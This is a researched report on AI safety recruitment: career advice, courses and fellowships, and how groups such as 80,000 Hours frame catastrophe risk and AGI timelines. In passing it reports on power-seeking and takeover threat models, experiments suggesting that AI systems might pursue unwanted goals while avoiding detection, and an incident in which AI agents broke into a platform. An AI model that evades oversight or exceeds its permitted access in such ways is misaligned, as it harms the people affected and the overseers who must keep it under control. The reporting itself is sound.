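# Urgency and catastrophe framing in AI safety recruitment and career advice

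## How do people enter AI safety work?

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The field is small and young, and it recruits through its own career advisers, free online courses, student groups and paid research fellowships. Practitioners call recruiting, training and placing people "field-building" to distinguish it from the research or policy work itself. Field-builders tell newcomers, among other things, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that it may arrive soon.

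The catastrophe in question is usually existential. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hilton (2022) used "existential" for risks that could cause human extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for example if AI systems took control and humanity never regained a say over its future. A risk estimate is a stated probability of such a catastrophe from AI, usually within a given period. Hilton estimated around 10% within 100 years, but warned that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others far above 50%.

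Most of the worry is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Definitions vary. In its May 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) means systems that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, such as scientific research or running a business, whereas Hilton wrote of machines that outperform humans in many, if not all, tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or something like it will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years. 80,000 Hours (2025) gave a fairly short timeline when it called AGI by 2030 "plausible". Two people can give different timelines because they expect different rates of progress, or merely because one defines AGI more strictly.

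### From a video to a job

A software engineer in their twenties with no contacts in the field might watch 80,000 Hours' 34-minute YouTube film about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human ability within a few years. The film had 5.1 million views by the time 80,000 Hours published a review of its work up to mid-2025.

80,000 Hours began in October 2011, according to its co-founder MacAskill, who says its original purpose was to help young people use the 80,000 hours of a career to make a difference. It is one of several organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but did not turn its proactive effort to AGI until early 2025. According to its *Half-year update*, it had 50 staff by early 2026. They run a website, a podcast, a video channel,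 a job board, a headhunting service and one-to-one advising. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists about £45 million in donations up to January 2026, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work.

The engineer applies for an advising call. The call is free, but most applicants don't get one. In 2024, 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications, and it has since become more selective. After advising about 1,400 people there, Kasewa listed common questions in *Sudhanshu Kasewa's quick takes*. The questions start with the caller's current job and what it involves. They help callers notice their motives, weigh personal needs against the wish to have an impact, and find gaps in their plans. An adviser may also introduce the caller to someone in the field or recommend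 a course.

For a beginner, that course is often one from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Its founders ran a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals and another on alternative proteins before they launched BlueDot Impact as a separate organisation in August 2022. The first AI safety course under the new name had 400 participants. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, by November 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, and the organisation had raised $71 million, had 20 staff and a headquarters in San Francisco, and planned to grow to 50 staff within a year.

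Newcomers can start with a free 90-minute course. The main introduction, described in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, is also free and takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Each unit has three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour video discussion with about eight other participants and a facilitator. BlueDot asks for no particular background and tells people to apply even if they doubt they are a good fit. It also offers career transition grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job after the course.

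Several programs train people who have learned the arguments in a 25-hour course but are not yet researchers. ARENA runs an in-person bootcamp of about a month that teaches the engineering skills needed for alignment research. ML4Good (2026) runs camps of about nine days for some 20 people, and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step such as a BlueDot course. SPAR and AI Safety Camp place people on part-time research projects, mostly online, under someone more experienced, while ERA runs a full-time fellowship in Cambridge, England. Students may encounter the field earlier, through a university group. In a 2026 review of field-building careers, 80,000 Hours says that a group like Harvard's AI Safety Student Team can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but that such groups easily fall apart without strong organisers.

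MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is among the best-known full-time fellowships. It too began as a student project, run part-time at Stanford. Fellows now spend 12 weeks, mainly in Berkeley or London, doing research under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind or from an independent group. A research manager helps keep each project on track. In August 2026, MATS was offering fellows $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing on the technical tracks. It counted 631 alumni at that time; when recruiting for summer 2026, it had reported 446 fellows. Grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy support programs of this kind.

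Applying to MATS can take many hours. The first form includes two long-answer questions, a 20-minute reasoning test and some track-specific questions, and MATS advises setting aside a few hours for it. Applicants to the empirical track who advance may face a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors then hold interviews and set their own tests. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on one unsuccessful MATS application: four on the general form, thirteen on questions for particular mentors, two on the coding test and three on a mentor's work test.

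yeedrag had heard that 8% of applicants got into that cohort. The estimate in *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* is 3% to 10% for full-time paid fellowships in general, and the same guide suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the median successful applicant already has a first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference or something equivalent. Neither percentage is an official figure. MATS also says that it welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they can show strong reasoning, so the bar may be less uniform than the guide implies.

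This route is also slow for anyone who thinks AGI may arrive by 2030. Applications for the winter 2027 MATS cohort closed on September 6, 2026, offers went out in November, and the program runs from January 19 to April 10. An engineer who began the BlueDot course five weeks before the deadline would finish MATS about eight months after starting the course. Most fellows who apply for a further six to twelve months of funded research get it, which brings the total to between fourteen and twenty months.

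The last step is the job search. In a review, 80,000 Hours reports that some openings draw hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction of them have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. Organisations can struggle to fill posts, especially senior ones. The same review cites an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that around 2,000 people would train as AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 in other kinds of fellowships, although people who can run things are in high demand.

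Plenty of people skip most of these steps. Someone heading for policy might instead join the three-month fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which had 74 people in 2025. An experienced security engineer may not need a fellowship. In August 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026) reported that about half of the people who got the jobs it ran searches for had never been in its database, though they may well have watched the videos or taken a course.

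### What a recruiter can appeal to

At each of these steps, someone gives the engineer reasons to continue. Catastrophe framing presents the career choice mainly through how bad the outcome could be, and urgency framing mainly through how little time is left to act. Recruiters often use both in one paragraph, but either can appear without the other. A recruiter who put the chance of extinction at 20% but expected dangerous systems around 2090 would be arguing from catastrophe with hardly any urgency. One who said that governments will settle the rules for AI in the next two years, and that those rules could be better or worse, would be arguing from urgency without mentioning extinction.

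Timelines and risk estimates affect each other. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* treats recent signs that very powerful AI is closer than it had seemed as a reason to think the risk is higher, since there may be less time to solve the problems. On that view, telling a recruit that AGI is near also implies that catastrophe is more likely.

Other appeals need neither fear nor a deadline. Recruiters can appeal to neglectedness, arguing that so few people do the work that one more makes a noticeable difference. They can also appeal to a recruit's ability to help, arguing that effort can make progress on the problem and that this particular person has something to offer. BlueDot Impact does this when it tells applicants that it cares about what they will do next, not about their CVs. Recruiters also offer ordinary career benefits, such as a salary, contacts and a name that employers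 recognise. BlueDot's November 2026 home page opens with neglectedness ("Only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well") and then turns to building a career fast and getting noticed by hiring managers. Its AGI Strategy page, one click away, carries warnings from political and industry leaders about a narrowing window and loss of control. Someone who signs up after reading both pages has seen nearly every kind of appeal, so it would be hard to tell which one persuaded them.

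### How many people work in the field

The neglectedness appeal depends on a headcount, and the published headcounts do not measure the same thing.

Hilton estimated in 2022 that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe, about two-thirds of them in technical research. Hilton used AI Watch, a database of people in the field, and judged what share of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on existential risk. These judgements were rough, and Hilton's 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 to 1,500 people. Hilton left out the staff of 80,000 Hours, including Hilton, along with people still training for the field and anyone whose work on AI ethics or safety did not concern existential risk.

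A 2025 organisation-by-organisation count found 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in AI safety, about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work. 80,000 Hours suspects that this is too low, because the count covers only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety. It misses, for instance, an academic who studies the same problems in an ordinary computer science department. The count is also inflated somewhat by staff at the listed organisations who don't work on safety. An earlier round of the same count found 400 for 2022, so the total grew a little under threefold in three years.

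80,000 Hours later estimated that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks of any kind, including many who do not work on AI systems that seek power for themselves. A good part of the apparent tenfold growth in a few years, from 300 to 1,100 to a few thousand, comes from this widening definition. The field has certainly grown, however. 80,000 Hours puts the full-time workforce at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025.

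The available figures for 2026 are round numbers. The May strategy from 80,000 Hours gives "only a few thousand people", and BlueDot's home page gave the same number in November. An undated BlueDot Impact post, *Startup studio*, gives a more specific figure of roughly 2,000 people working full-time, compared with the 100,000 that BlueDot believes the world needs by 2030. By any of these counts, the field is much smaller than older causes such as environmentalism, where a single charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people. If fellowships do produce some 2,300 people in 2026, that one year's fellows may come close to matching the whole existing workforce, even allowing for those who complete more than one fellowship.

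## How large and how near has 80,000 Hours said the danger is?

80,000 Hours was publishing estimates of AI risk before BlueDot Impact existed. Its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rose between 2017 and 2022, and its 2025 profile lists other people's estimates instead of giving its own. Its view of when advanced AI might arrive has changed more. In 2016 it wrote of superhuman AI arriving some time this century. In March 2025 it called AGI by 2030 plausible, and after January 2026 it changed that to "within the next decade".

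### The size of the risk

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours announced its first profile of the problem in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. It told readers that many experts saw a significant chance that people would build "superintelligence", or machines more capable than humans, this century. It described the danger as catastrophic accidents or misuse.

The following year Wiblin, then the organisation's research director, put the chance of "a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence" within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Wiblin did not explain the range, but listed the people 80,000 Hours had talked to. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set out the case for worry; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors; Jan Leike, a researcher at DeepMind; and Nate Soares, who ran the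 Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of the people on the list were already working on the problem or funding others to do so, which made them a skewed sample for estimating a probability, though they were well placed to explain the arguments.

80,000 Hours rated problems on scale, neglectedness and solvability, and its risk range of 1% to 10% supported a score of 15 out of 16 for AI's scale. Under solvability, Wiblin estimated that doubling the effort on the problem would reduce the risk by around 1%. If that means 1% of the existing risk, doubling the effort would reduce a 1% risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points. For a recruit who took both ends of the range seriously, the estimated benefit of the work would have varied by a factor of ten.

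It was also unclear how bad a "serious catastrophe" had to be. A critic later quoted another version of the summary with the words "severe, even existential", which suggests that the 1% to 10% included disasters from which humanity would recover. At some point 80,000 Hours moved its estimate to the top of that range. The *Public explainer on AI as an existential risk* quoted an older 80,000 Hours article that gave "something like 10%" for the same kind of event.

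Hilton's 10% in 2022 was specifically for an existential catastrophe, so the claim had become stronger even though the number had barely changed. Hilton described the figure as an overall guess that drew on other people's estimates, made by various methods, and warned that more research could change it significantly. The profile mainly gave Hilton's own views. The website director edited it and the chief executive reviewed it, and both broadly agreed with its conclusions.

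In the comments on the post, a reader asked who held the views "much higher than 50%" that Hilton had mentioned, because such figures seemed to them too high for a rational prediction. Another commenter replied that Soares, last they had heard, put the risk at around 80%, and that Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had recently given about the same figure. If that is right, by 2022 one of the people 80,000 Hours had consulted in 2017 put the risk far above the range it had published.

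80,000 Hours replaced Hilton's profile in 2025. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explained that the old article had made a mostly theoretical case. The new one draws on recent experiments which suggest that AI systems might develop goals people wouldn't like, undermine humanity to achieve them and avoid detection while doing so. 80,000 Hours writes that it feels very uncertain about the chance of a catastrophe, and lists estimates from others, including "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events.

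| Who made the estimate | Event | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of a report by Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | 0.00002% to more than 77% |
| Carlsmith | The same | 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | The same | 2070 | Median of 0.3%; 1% as a group after discussion |
| AI researchers in a survey by Katja Grace, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | No date given | Median of 5% |
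| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% on average |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |

Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), part of a research project at Open Philanthropy, informed much of the 2025 profile. Its estimate has the most explicit method of those in the table. The argument has six premises, including that there will be strong incentives to build advanced systems that can plan and act, and that safe versions will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold, and multiplied the probabilities.

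The result is very sensitive to the inputs. For example, six premises at a hypothetical 60% each give just under 5%, while six at 80% give about 26%. Some readers objected that splitting a claim into many steps lowers the total, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability and because the premises may leave out other routes to the conclusion. Carlsmith agreed that this could happen, but replied that not splitting the claim can hide how many things have to go wrong together. Carlsmith treated the 5% as uncertain, with low and high estimates of 0.1% and 40%.

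80,000 Hours does not average these figures or choose among them. It says that of all the possible existential threats it has reviewed, one from AI seems the most likely, and that even a 1% chance of something like human extinction deserves to be taken very seriously. A reader can therefore accept the conclusion without accepting Hilton's 10%. The missing figure does not mean that 80,000 Hours has become less worried, because Hilton's estimate covered every way in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe, while the 2025 profile covers only AI systems that seek power for themselves.

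A threshold of 1% may be enough to show that a problem matters, but not that it matters more than another. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026), 80,000 Hours conceded that uncertainty about how fast AI will change the world makes it harder to weigh AI against problems such as factory farming. It also acknowledged that many credible people think the risks are lower than it does. In the same article, 80,000 Hours argues that society should prepare for a very rapid transformation by AI even if the chance of one is only about 10%. Readers could easily confuse this figure with Hilton's 10%, which refers to a different event.

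### The dates

Wiblin's 2017 profile also cited a survey of the 100 most-cited living computer science researchers. More than half of the 29 who answered thought "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, was more likely than not by 2050. Based on such surveys, Wiblin estimated a chance of perhaps 10% that human-level AI would arrive between 2027 and 2037. In 2022, Hilton expected substantial progress over "the next few decades".

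80,000 Hours turned its focus to AGI in March 2025. It justified the change by saying that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most of its staff would not have predicted five years earlier, though "far from guaranteed". It left the full defence of this claim for a later guide. In the meantime it cited the combined forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site; work by the research group Epoch on what might limit the growth of AI systems; the views of people inside leading AI companies; and a review of the arguments on both sides, whose author was about to join its staff.

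These sources support the word "plausible" and little more. The Metaculus forecast for AGI at the start of 2025 was July 2031, which is after 2030. Company insiders see unreleased systems before anyone else, but they have a commercial reason to sound confident.

80,000 Hours kept its existing articles online and went ahead with a general career book. It planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI, and set a higher bar for listing such jobs on its job board. Its one-to-one advisers were already prioritizing people interested in AI, so the new strategy changed their work less than it changed the website, where time spent on an article about another subject is time not spent on one about AGI.

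In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, co-founder Benjamin Todd explained the focus on 2030. The computing power used to train AI was growing about fourfold a year and the efficiency of training methods about threefold, for a combined gain of roughly twelvefold a year. Sustaining that pace takes an ever larger share of the economy and ever more researchers, and Todd expected it to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. To a first approximation, then, either AGI arrives within about five years or progress slows a great deal. This argument makes the years around 2030 unusually important, but it doesn't make AGI by then more likely than not. Todd claimed that the chance of an AGI-driven technological explosion before 2030 was high enough to act on.

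In June 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) told its newsletter subscribers that there was "a good chance" AGI would not be here by 2030. This is consistent with the announcement, because an event with a 30% chance, for example, is plausible but will probably not happen. But a newcomer who hears only that AGI by 2030 is plausible will be in more of a hurry than one who hears that it probably won't come by then.

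Over the rest of 2025, many forecasters moved their dates later. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gave two main technical reasons. First, AI companies had trained a new kind of "reasoning" model by rewarding correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, but the skill mostly had not carried over to messier tasks such as booking a flight, despite hopes that it would. Second, more than two-thirds of the new models' improvement seemed to come from giving them longer to think. Companies pay for that thinking time with every question, and there were not enough chips to keep multiplying it. By the end of January 2026, the Metaculus forecast had moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

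At the end of January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed the wording of its strategy page, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, from AGI by 2030 to AGI "within the next decade". In a footnote, it explains that it still finds AGI by 2030 plausible, but thinks 2030 to 2035 is more likely than the years before 2030, and gives neither period a probability above 50%.

Very different forecasts fit the footnote's description. One person might put a 30% chance on AGI arriving before 2030, 40% on 2030–35, and 30% on later or never, for a 70% chance by 2035. Another might put 10%, 15% and 75% on the same periods, for a 25% chance by 2035. 80,000 Hours does not give its percentages there or say what changed its mind.

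Industry opinion had already begun to swing back toward shorter timelines in December 2025, when programmers found that new AI agents could carry out sizeable projects by themselves. In July 2026, Wiblin said in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the January episode might be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published". Wiblin's timelines had shortened by about a year since January, when Wiblin considered fully automated AI research imaginable in 2028 and plausible by 2029 or 2030. By July, Wiblin considered it imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. Wiblin also partly withdrew the argument about thinking time, because an analysis by Redwood Research had found that AI still cost only about 3% as much as a person for the tasks it completed.

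This was a personal view, and Wiblin still saw a very real chance of a slower path into the mid-2030s. Nobody knew how wide a range of skills an AI would need to run AI research by itself, or whether training on coding would make models good at open-ended work. Models might lack some ability that current methods can't easily teach, such as original insight. Even fully automated research might speed up progress only modestly if limited computing power held it back.

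In a May 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), Todd sketched three timelines for AI that outperforms people at most tasks, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau that lasts for decades, and argued that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. The interview also includes two probabilities from other people. Forecasters whom Todd had met in the San Francisco Bay Area, and who seemed to have the best records, put the chance that AI research would begin to be automated in 2026 at around 10%. Jack Clark of Anthropic had put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at 60%. Asked whether it would happen soon, Todd said "I don't know".

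Wiblin's years and the two probabilities refer to automated AI research, while the strategy page gives dates for AGI. Todd thinks automation could compress about five years of AI progress into one, so AGI might follow quickly, but it might not, for the reasons Wiblin gave. Someone can therefore expect automated research in 2028 and still think AGI will probably come after 2030.

80,000 Hours' strategy page still has the longer wording, and a newer landing page, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, also refers to "the next decade". Both dates depend partly on whether AI development is speeding up. METR, which informs the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, examines that question for one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

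If AI is making AI research much faster, that favours the shorter timelines, which depend on this feedback loop, but it doesn't show how soon the loop would lead to AGI. In July, Wiblin thought that models were still much worse at messy work, such as running a shop, than at cleanly specified work, and he had found no good measure of whether the gap was closing. So even a marked acceleration at one company would not be enough to establish whether 2028 or 2033 was the better forecast. We also won't know at the end of 2026 whether the forecasters' 10% for that year was a good estimate, since an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

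### Do low numbers mislead readers?

In 2021 a commenter on Carlsmith's draft accused effective altruists, including 80,000 Hours, of playing down the danger from AI.

The commenter's first example was a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, a leading funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky had estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10%" with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness. A lower bound is easier to defend than a best guess, and it may be enough to make a decision. But the commenter argued that readers never learn what the writer expects and become anchored to the lowest number in the writer's range.

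The complaint about 80,000 Hours was different, because its 2017 estimate did have an upper bound, but one the commenter thought was far too low. Based on private correspondence, the commenter believed that more than 80% of specialists in the field put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. In the commenter's view, 80,000 Hours had in effect told readers that nearly all of these specialists were wrong, without mentioning that it disagreed with them. The commenter also argued that the range should have been wider if the future of AI is so hard to predict.

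Another commenter doubted the 80% figure and offered to bet against it. Carlsmith said that it did not match what specialists outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had reported, and pointed to public estimates of 5% and 10%. Carlsmith also would not defer to people who work on AI safety as one might to a panel of climate scientists, because those who think the risk is tiny seldom join the field. Carlsmith partly agreed with the general point, saying that it is cautious to pay attention to the higher estimates when deciding what to work on. But Carlsmith distinguished this from giving a best guess, which a writer can distort by aiming high for safety's sake as well as by aiming low to avoid looking alarmist.

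Carlsmith was defending the report as its author, not replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours. The objection that the 2017 range was too low depends on a disputed count of specialists. It is harder to answer the objection that the range was too narrow, because 80,000 Hours itself now cites estimates both below and above it. Hilton's profile largely addressed that problem by reporting expert views from 0.5% to far above 50%, and Hilton allowed that either end might be right.

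The anchoring worry also partly applies to the 2025 profile. When 80,000 Hours writes that even a 1% chance would be serious, it means the 1% as a hypothetical minimum, whereas Karnofsky was reporting a belief. A hurried reader may confuse the two. The commenter recalled that a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had led journalists to conclude that the risk of a sudden or violent AI takeover was fairly low, although the cause was the essay's phrasing and not a lower bound. The 2025 profile gives estimates as high as 77% a few paragraphs earlier, which a careful reader can compare with the 1%. But the passage does not show whether 80,000 Hours' own estimate would be 2% or 20%.

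### What would make 80,000 Hours reverse course?

The other criticism concerns the dates. If short timelines justified the change of strategy, longer ones might justify reversing it, and a reader of the March 2025 announcement wanted 80,000 Hours to say in advance when it would do so. The reader suggested a public commitment to return to a broader range of causes if, for example, yearly investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models had not reached a stated benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people who work on other problems that AI safety was not taking over the effective altruism movement permanently.

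Others objected to the shift itself. One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to keep its old name and site for all causes and launch the AGI work as a sister organisation, arguing that newer groups could not quickly replace a trusted adviser with a thirteen-year record. A staff member replied that a separate site was still possible, but that the existing one did not convey the urgency the organisation believed was warranted. Another commenter, who worked on AI full-time, accepted that timelines had shortened but did not think the case for AGI as an existential risk had obviously become stronger. The announcement had given new reasons to expect AGI soon but had not included a new estimate of the danger.

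80,000 Hours says it has a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its overall approach, but aims to change its plans if the evidence changes. It says it might re-evaluate in response to news about the likely course of AI or about how much good the new strategy is doing. It also says that it plans to identify signs that the strategy is going wrong, so that it can react quickly, and that it would revisit its priorities after 2025. In the comments, staff added that they would watch for unexpected downsides and check whether events were matching their expectations. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined, said the shift could prove a mistake because it might put off part of the audience, overestimate the danger from AI, or damage the effective altruism community in the long run. Messinger thought the answer was a mixture of debating these points and waiting to see how the bets turned out.

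None of these answers includes a number or a date. The strategy page still says that 80,000 Hours plans to identify signs, but it doesn't list any. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours decided that AGI was more likely to come in 2030–35 than before 2030. It changed the wording and kept the strategy. That is defensible if the case for working on AI is nearly as good with ten years to go as with five. But AGI "by 2030" was the first reason in the original announcement, and if that date can move without changing the strategy, an outsider has trouble telling how far it would have to move before the strategy changed.

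A commitment like the one the reader proposed would have made no difference so far. Wiblin put the AI industry's capital spending for 2026 at perhaps $600 billion, so investment is unlikely to have fallen below a set minimum, and a benchmark for 2030 is not yet due. Going by Todd's argument, the commitment would start to matter around 2032. If AI companies can't keep expanding their computing power at the present rate much beyond then, and AGI has not arrived, the chance of its arriving in any given year should fall. 80,000 Hours has not said on its strategy page what it would do in that case.

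## What do courses and fellowships tell the people they want to recruit?

Unlike 80,000 Hours, the courses and fellowships that its readers go on to apply for mostly don't publish many numbers, as three calls for applications illustrate. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* invited people to a course in February 2023 where they could "engage, evaluate and debate these arguments". Two years later, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) began its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* with "Transformative AI is coming. What will you do?" When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS called reducing risks from unaligned AI "one of the world's most urgent and talent-constrained problems".

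None of the three calls contains a risk estimate. Only CAISH gave even a loose timeframe, writing that AI could reshape the world "potentially within just years". BlueDot and MATS have used more urgent language since 2022, but they also write at length about what recruits will get from their programs.

### BlueDot's courses from 2022 to 2026

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, designed the curriculum for AGI Safety Fundamentals, BlueDot's original alignment course. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), Ngo advertised the January to March 2022 round much as a university might advertise a seminar. Participants would read for eight weeks, meet weekly in groups of four to six, and finish with their own project. Ngo expected people with technical backgrounds to benefit most. The closest Ngo came to arguing that the field was neglected was to remark that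 it was new, "with lots of room to explore".

One 30-minute reading in the first week covered when AGI might arrive. It summarised a report on how much computing power it would take to train neural networks as large as human brains to do highly impactful work. The report concluded that this would probably be feasible within four decades, with a lot of uncertainty. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a fuller syllabus from later in 2022, Ngo asked discussion groups not to spend too long on timelines, because most of the course did not depend on strong claims about them. Ngo also suggested that participants consider what evidence would move their expectations in either direction. One discussion prompt was about the most plausible ways people might never build AGI with transformative effects, and how likely those were.

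The prompts invited doubt, but the required readings did not always support it. In a comment on Ngo's announcement, a participant from an earlier round pointed out that the new readings for week two assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals. The participant had assumed the same until an earlier version of the course showed that this wasn't logically necessary. Ngo agreed and swapped in two sections of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. These covered timelines and incentives, so participants could finish the week without reaching the part where Carlsmith gives his 5% estimate. In the later syllabus, even those two sections were optional.

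BlueDot's tone had changed by late 2024, when it advertised a much shorter course. BlueDot Impact's *5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* opens with "AI is evolving fast" and describes the need for capable people as growing just as quickly. In BlueDot Impact's *Intro to Transformative AI* (2025), "fast" became "unprecedented speed". The format suited the message, since participants now spent three hours a day for five days instead of eight weeks. BlueDot gave no date for AGI and no probability of disaster, and did not mention extinction. The only deadline came from ordinary marketing, which urged applicants to hurry to secure one of the 20 places on each course.

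Career benefits were at least as prominent. BlueDot Impact promised "context and connections" and named Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the places where its graduates worked. The effective altruism movement's website listed BlueDot's *Intro to Transformative AI* partly as a way to build career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more effective.

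The course itself was more alarming than the advertisement, though not at first. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* covered the benefits of AI, and its readings included "The costs of caution" and "Machines of Loving Grace", an optimistic essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Unit 4* covered the risks, with readings that ranged from "Deadly by Default" to *What risks does AI pose?*, a broad overview by Jones, a member of BlueDot's staff. The overview starts with harms that already exist, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy.

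BlueDot Impact pitches its current main course, AGI Strategy, to people who doubt that the companies building AGI have "a serious plan for making it go well". This is a variant of the neglectedness appeal, since it implies that the people with the most influence over the problem are not handling it properly. BlueDot mentions both "extraordinary flourishing" and "catastrophic harm" as possible outcomes. It promises that participants will examine how quickly AGI could come, but gives no estimate of its own on the course page. The only date there is in a quotation from Amodei, who says that AI could surpass almost all humans at almost everything "shortly after 2027". A newcomer may well take this as BlueDot's own forecast, although quoting it is not an endorsement. Higher on the page, BlueDot lists 25 organisations where its alumni work, and the first benefit it promises is "a launchpad for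 your AI safety career".

BlueDot Impact also rewrote the syllabus during 2026. The first unit was called "Racing to a Better Future" and opened with an exercise in imagining that future. It is now called "The Race to AGI" and opens with "What's at stake?". The unit now includes a session on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform, as METR's investigation described. The first hour is now more about danger, although both versions ask participants what future they want. The newer outline also has a session on objections and another in which participants make their own assessment.

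This course spends far more time on the pace of AI than the old one did. The earlier 2026 outline set aside almost three hours for what drives AI progress and whether it will accelerate, while Ngo's course had a single half-hour reading. This is partly because Ngo was teaching technical alignment, while AGI Strategy covers the wider situation. BlueDot's course materials also include outside forecasts. BlueDot has recorded Toner's essay *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, in which Toner argues that even conservative experts now expect human-level AI within decades. Participants can therefore come away with a timeline that BlueDot never put on an application page.

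BlueDot Impact uses its strongest language for people who might join its staff. On a jobs site, it described the gap between the speed of AI and the growth of the safety workforce as "the most dangerous mismatch of our time" and said its team was working as fast as it could to close it. In *About this blog*, written for a general reader, BlueDot puts the same idea more mildly, saying that too few people are working to make AI go well.

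### How MATS came to call the problem urgent

When MATS was new, it made almost no attempt to persuade applicants that AI was dangerous. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran the program at first, gave no risk estimate or timeline in its announcement for summer 2022 and didn't call the problem urgent. It named six mentors and described its ideal applicant, who already knew about as much as a graduate of Ngo's course, had done technical research and was strongly motivated to pursue a career in alignment. For the following winter, SERI preferred applicants who had this motivation "particularly on longtermist grounds", meaning out of concern for the very long-term future.

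Applicants were supposed to be convinced before they applied. AI Safety Camp took the same approach for its 2022 round, which it recommended to people who had read enough to be "convinced of the importance of the problem". A fellowship that recruits from courses like Ngo's can rely on those courses to teach the arguments for the problem's importance.

SERI told applicants they could skip the section explaining its reasoning. It believed that many potential researchers had enough talent but lacked mentors, colleagues, money or a tolerance for risk. The program provided mentors, colleagues and money, and the money made the risk easier to bear. Participants who completed every stage received $22,000 in grants, and SERI also covered their expenses. Mentors' time was the scarcest resource, so SERI would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. It therefore had little to gain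 from using a more stirring advertisement to attract more applications.

By summer 2026, MATS was making a broader pitch. It called the problem urgent and said that ambitious people "from a wide range of backgrounds" could contribute. Around these two sentences, it listed practical inducements: more than 100 past mentors, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, free housing, praise from people who run AI safety organisations, a participant rating of 9.4 out of 10, and figures on where alumni work. The offer would be the same without the word "urgent". MATS had also offered money in 2022, when the grants were larger, but since then it had gained a record to advertise.

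"Urgent" is also vague. MATS did not say in that announcement what might happen or by when, so a reader who expected AGI in 2045 could agree with every line. "Talent-constrained" is a claim about neglectedness, and it would be true even if there were plenty of time.

MATS did use this language with people outside the field. Eric Dhan, who works on operations there, sent a nearly identical sentence to a mailing list for language researchers. He then described the stipend, the offices and the alumni record, so his message had much the same mix as the announcement MATS had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

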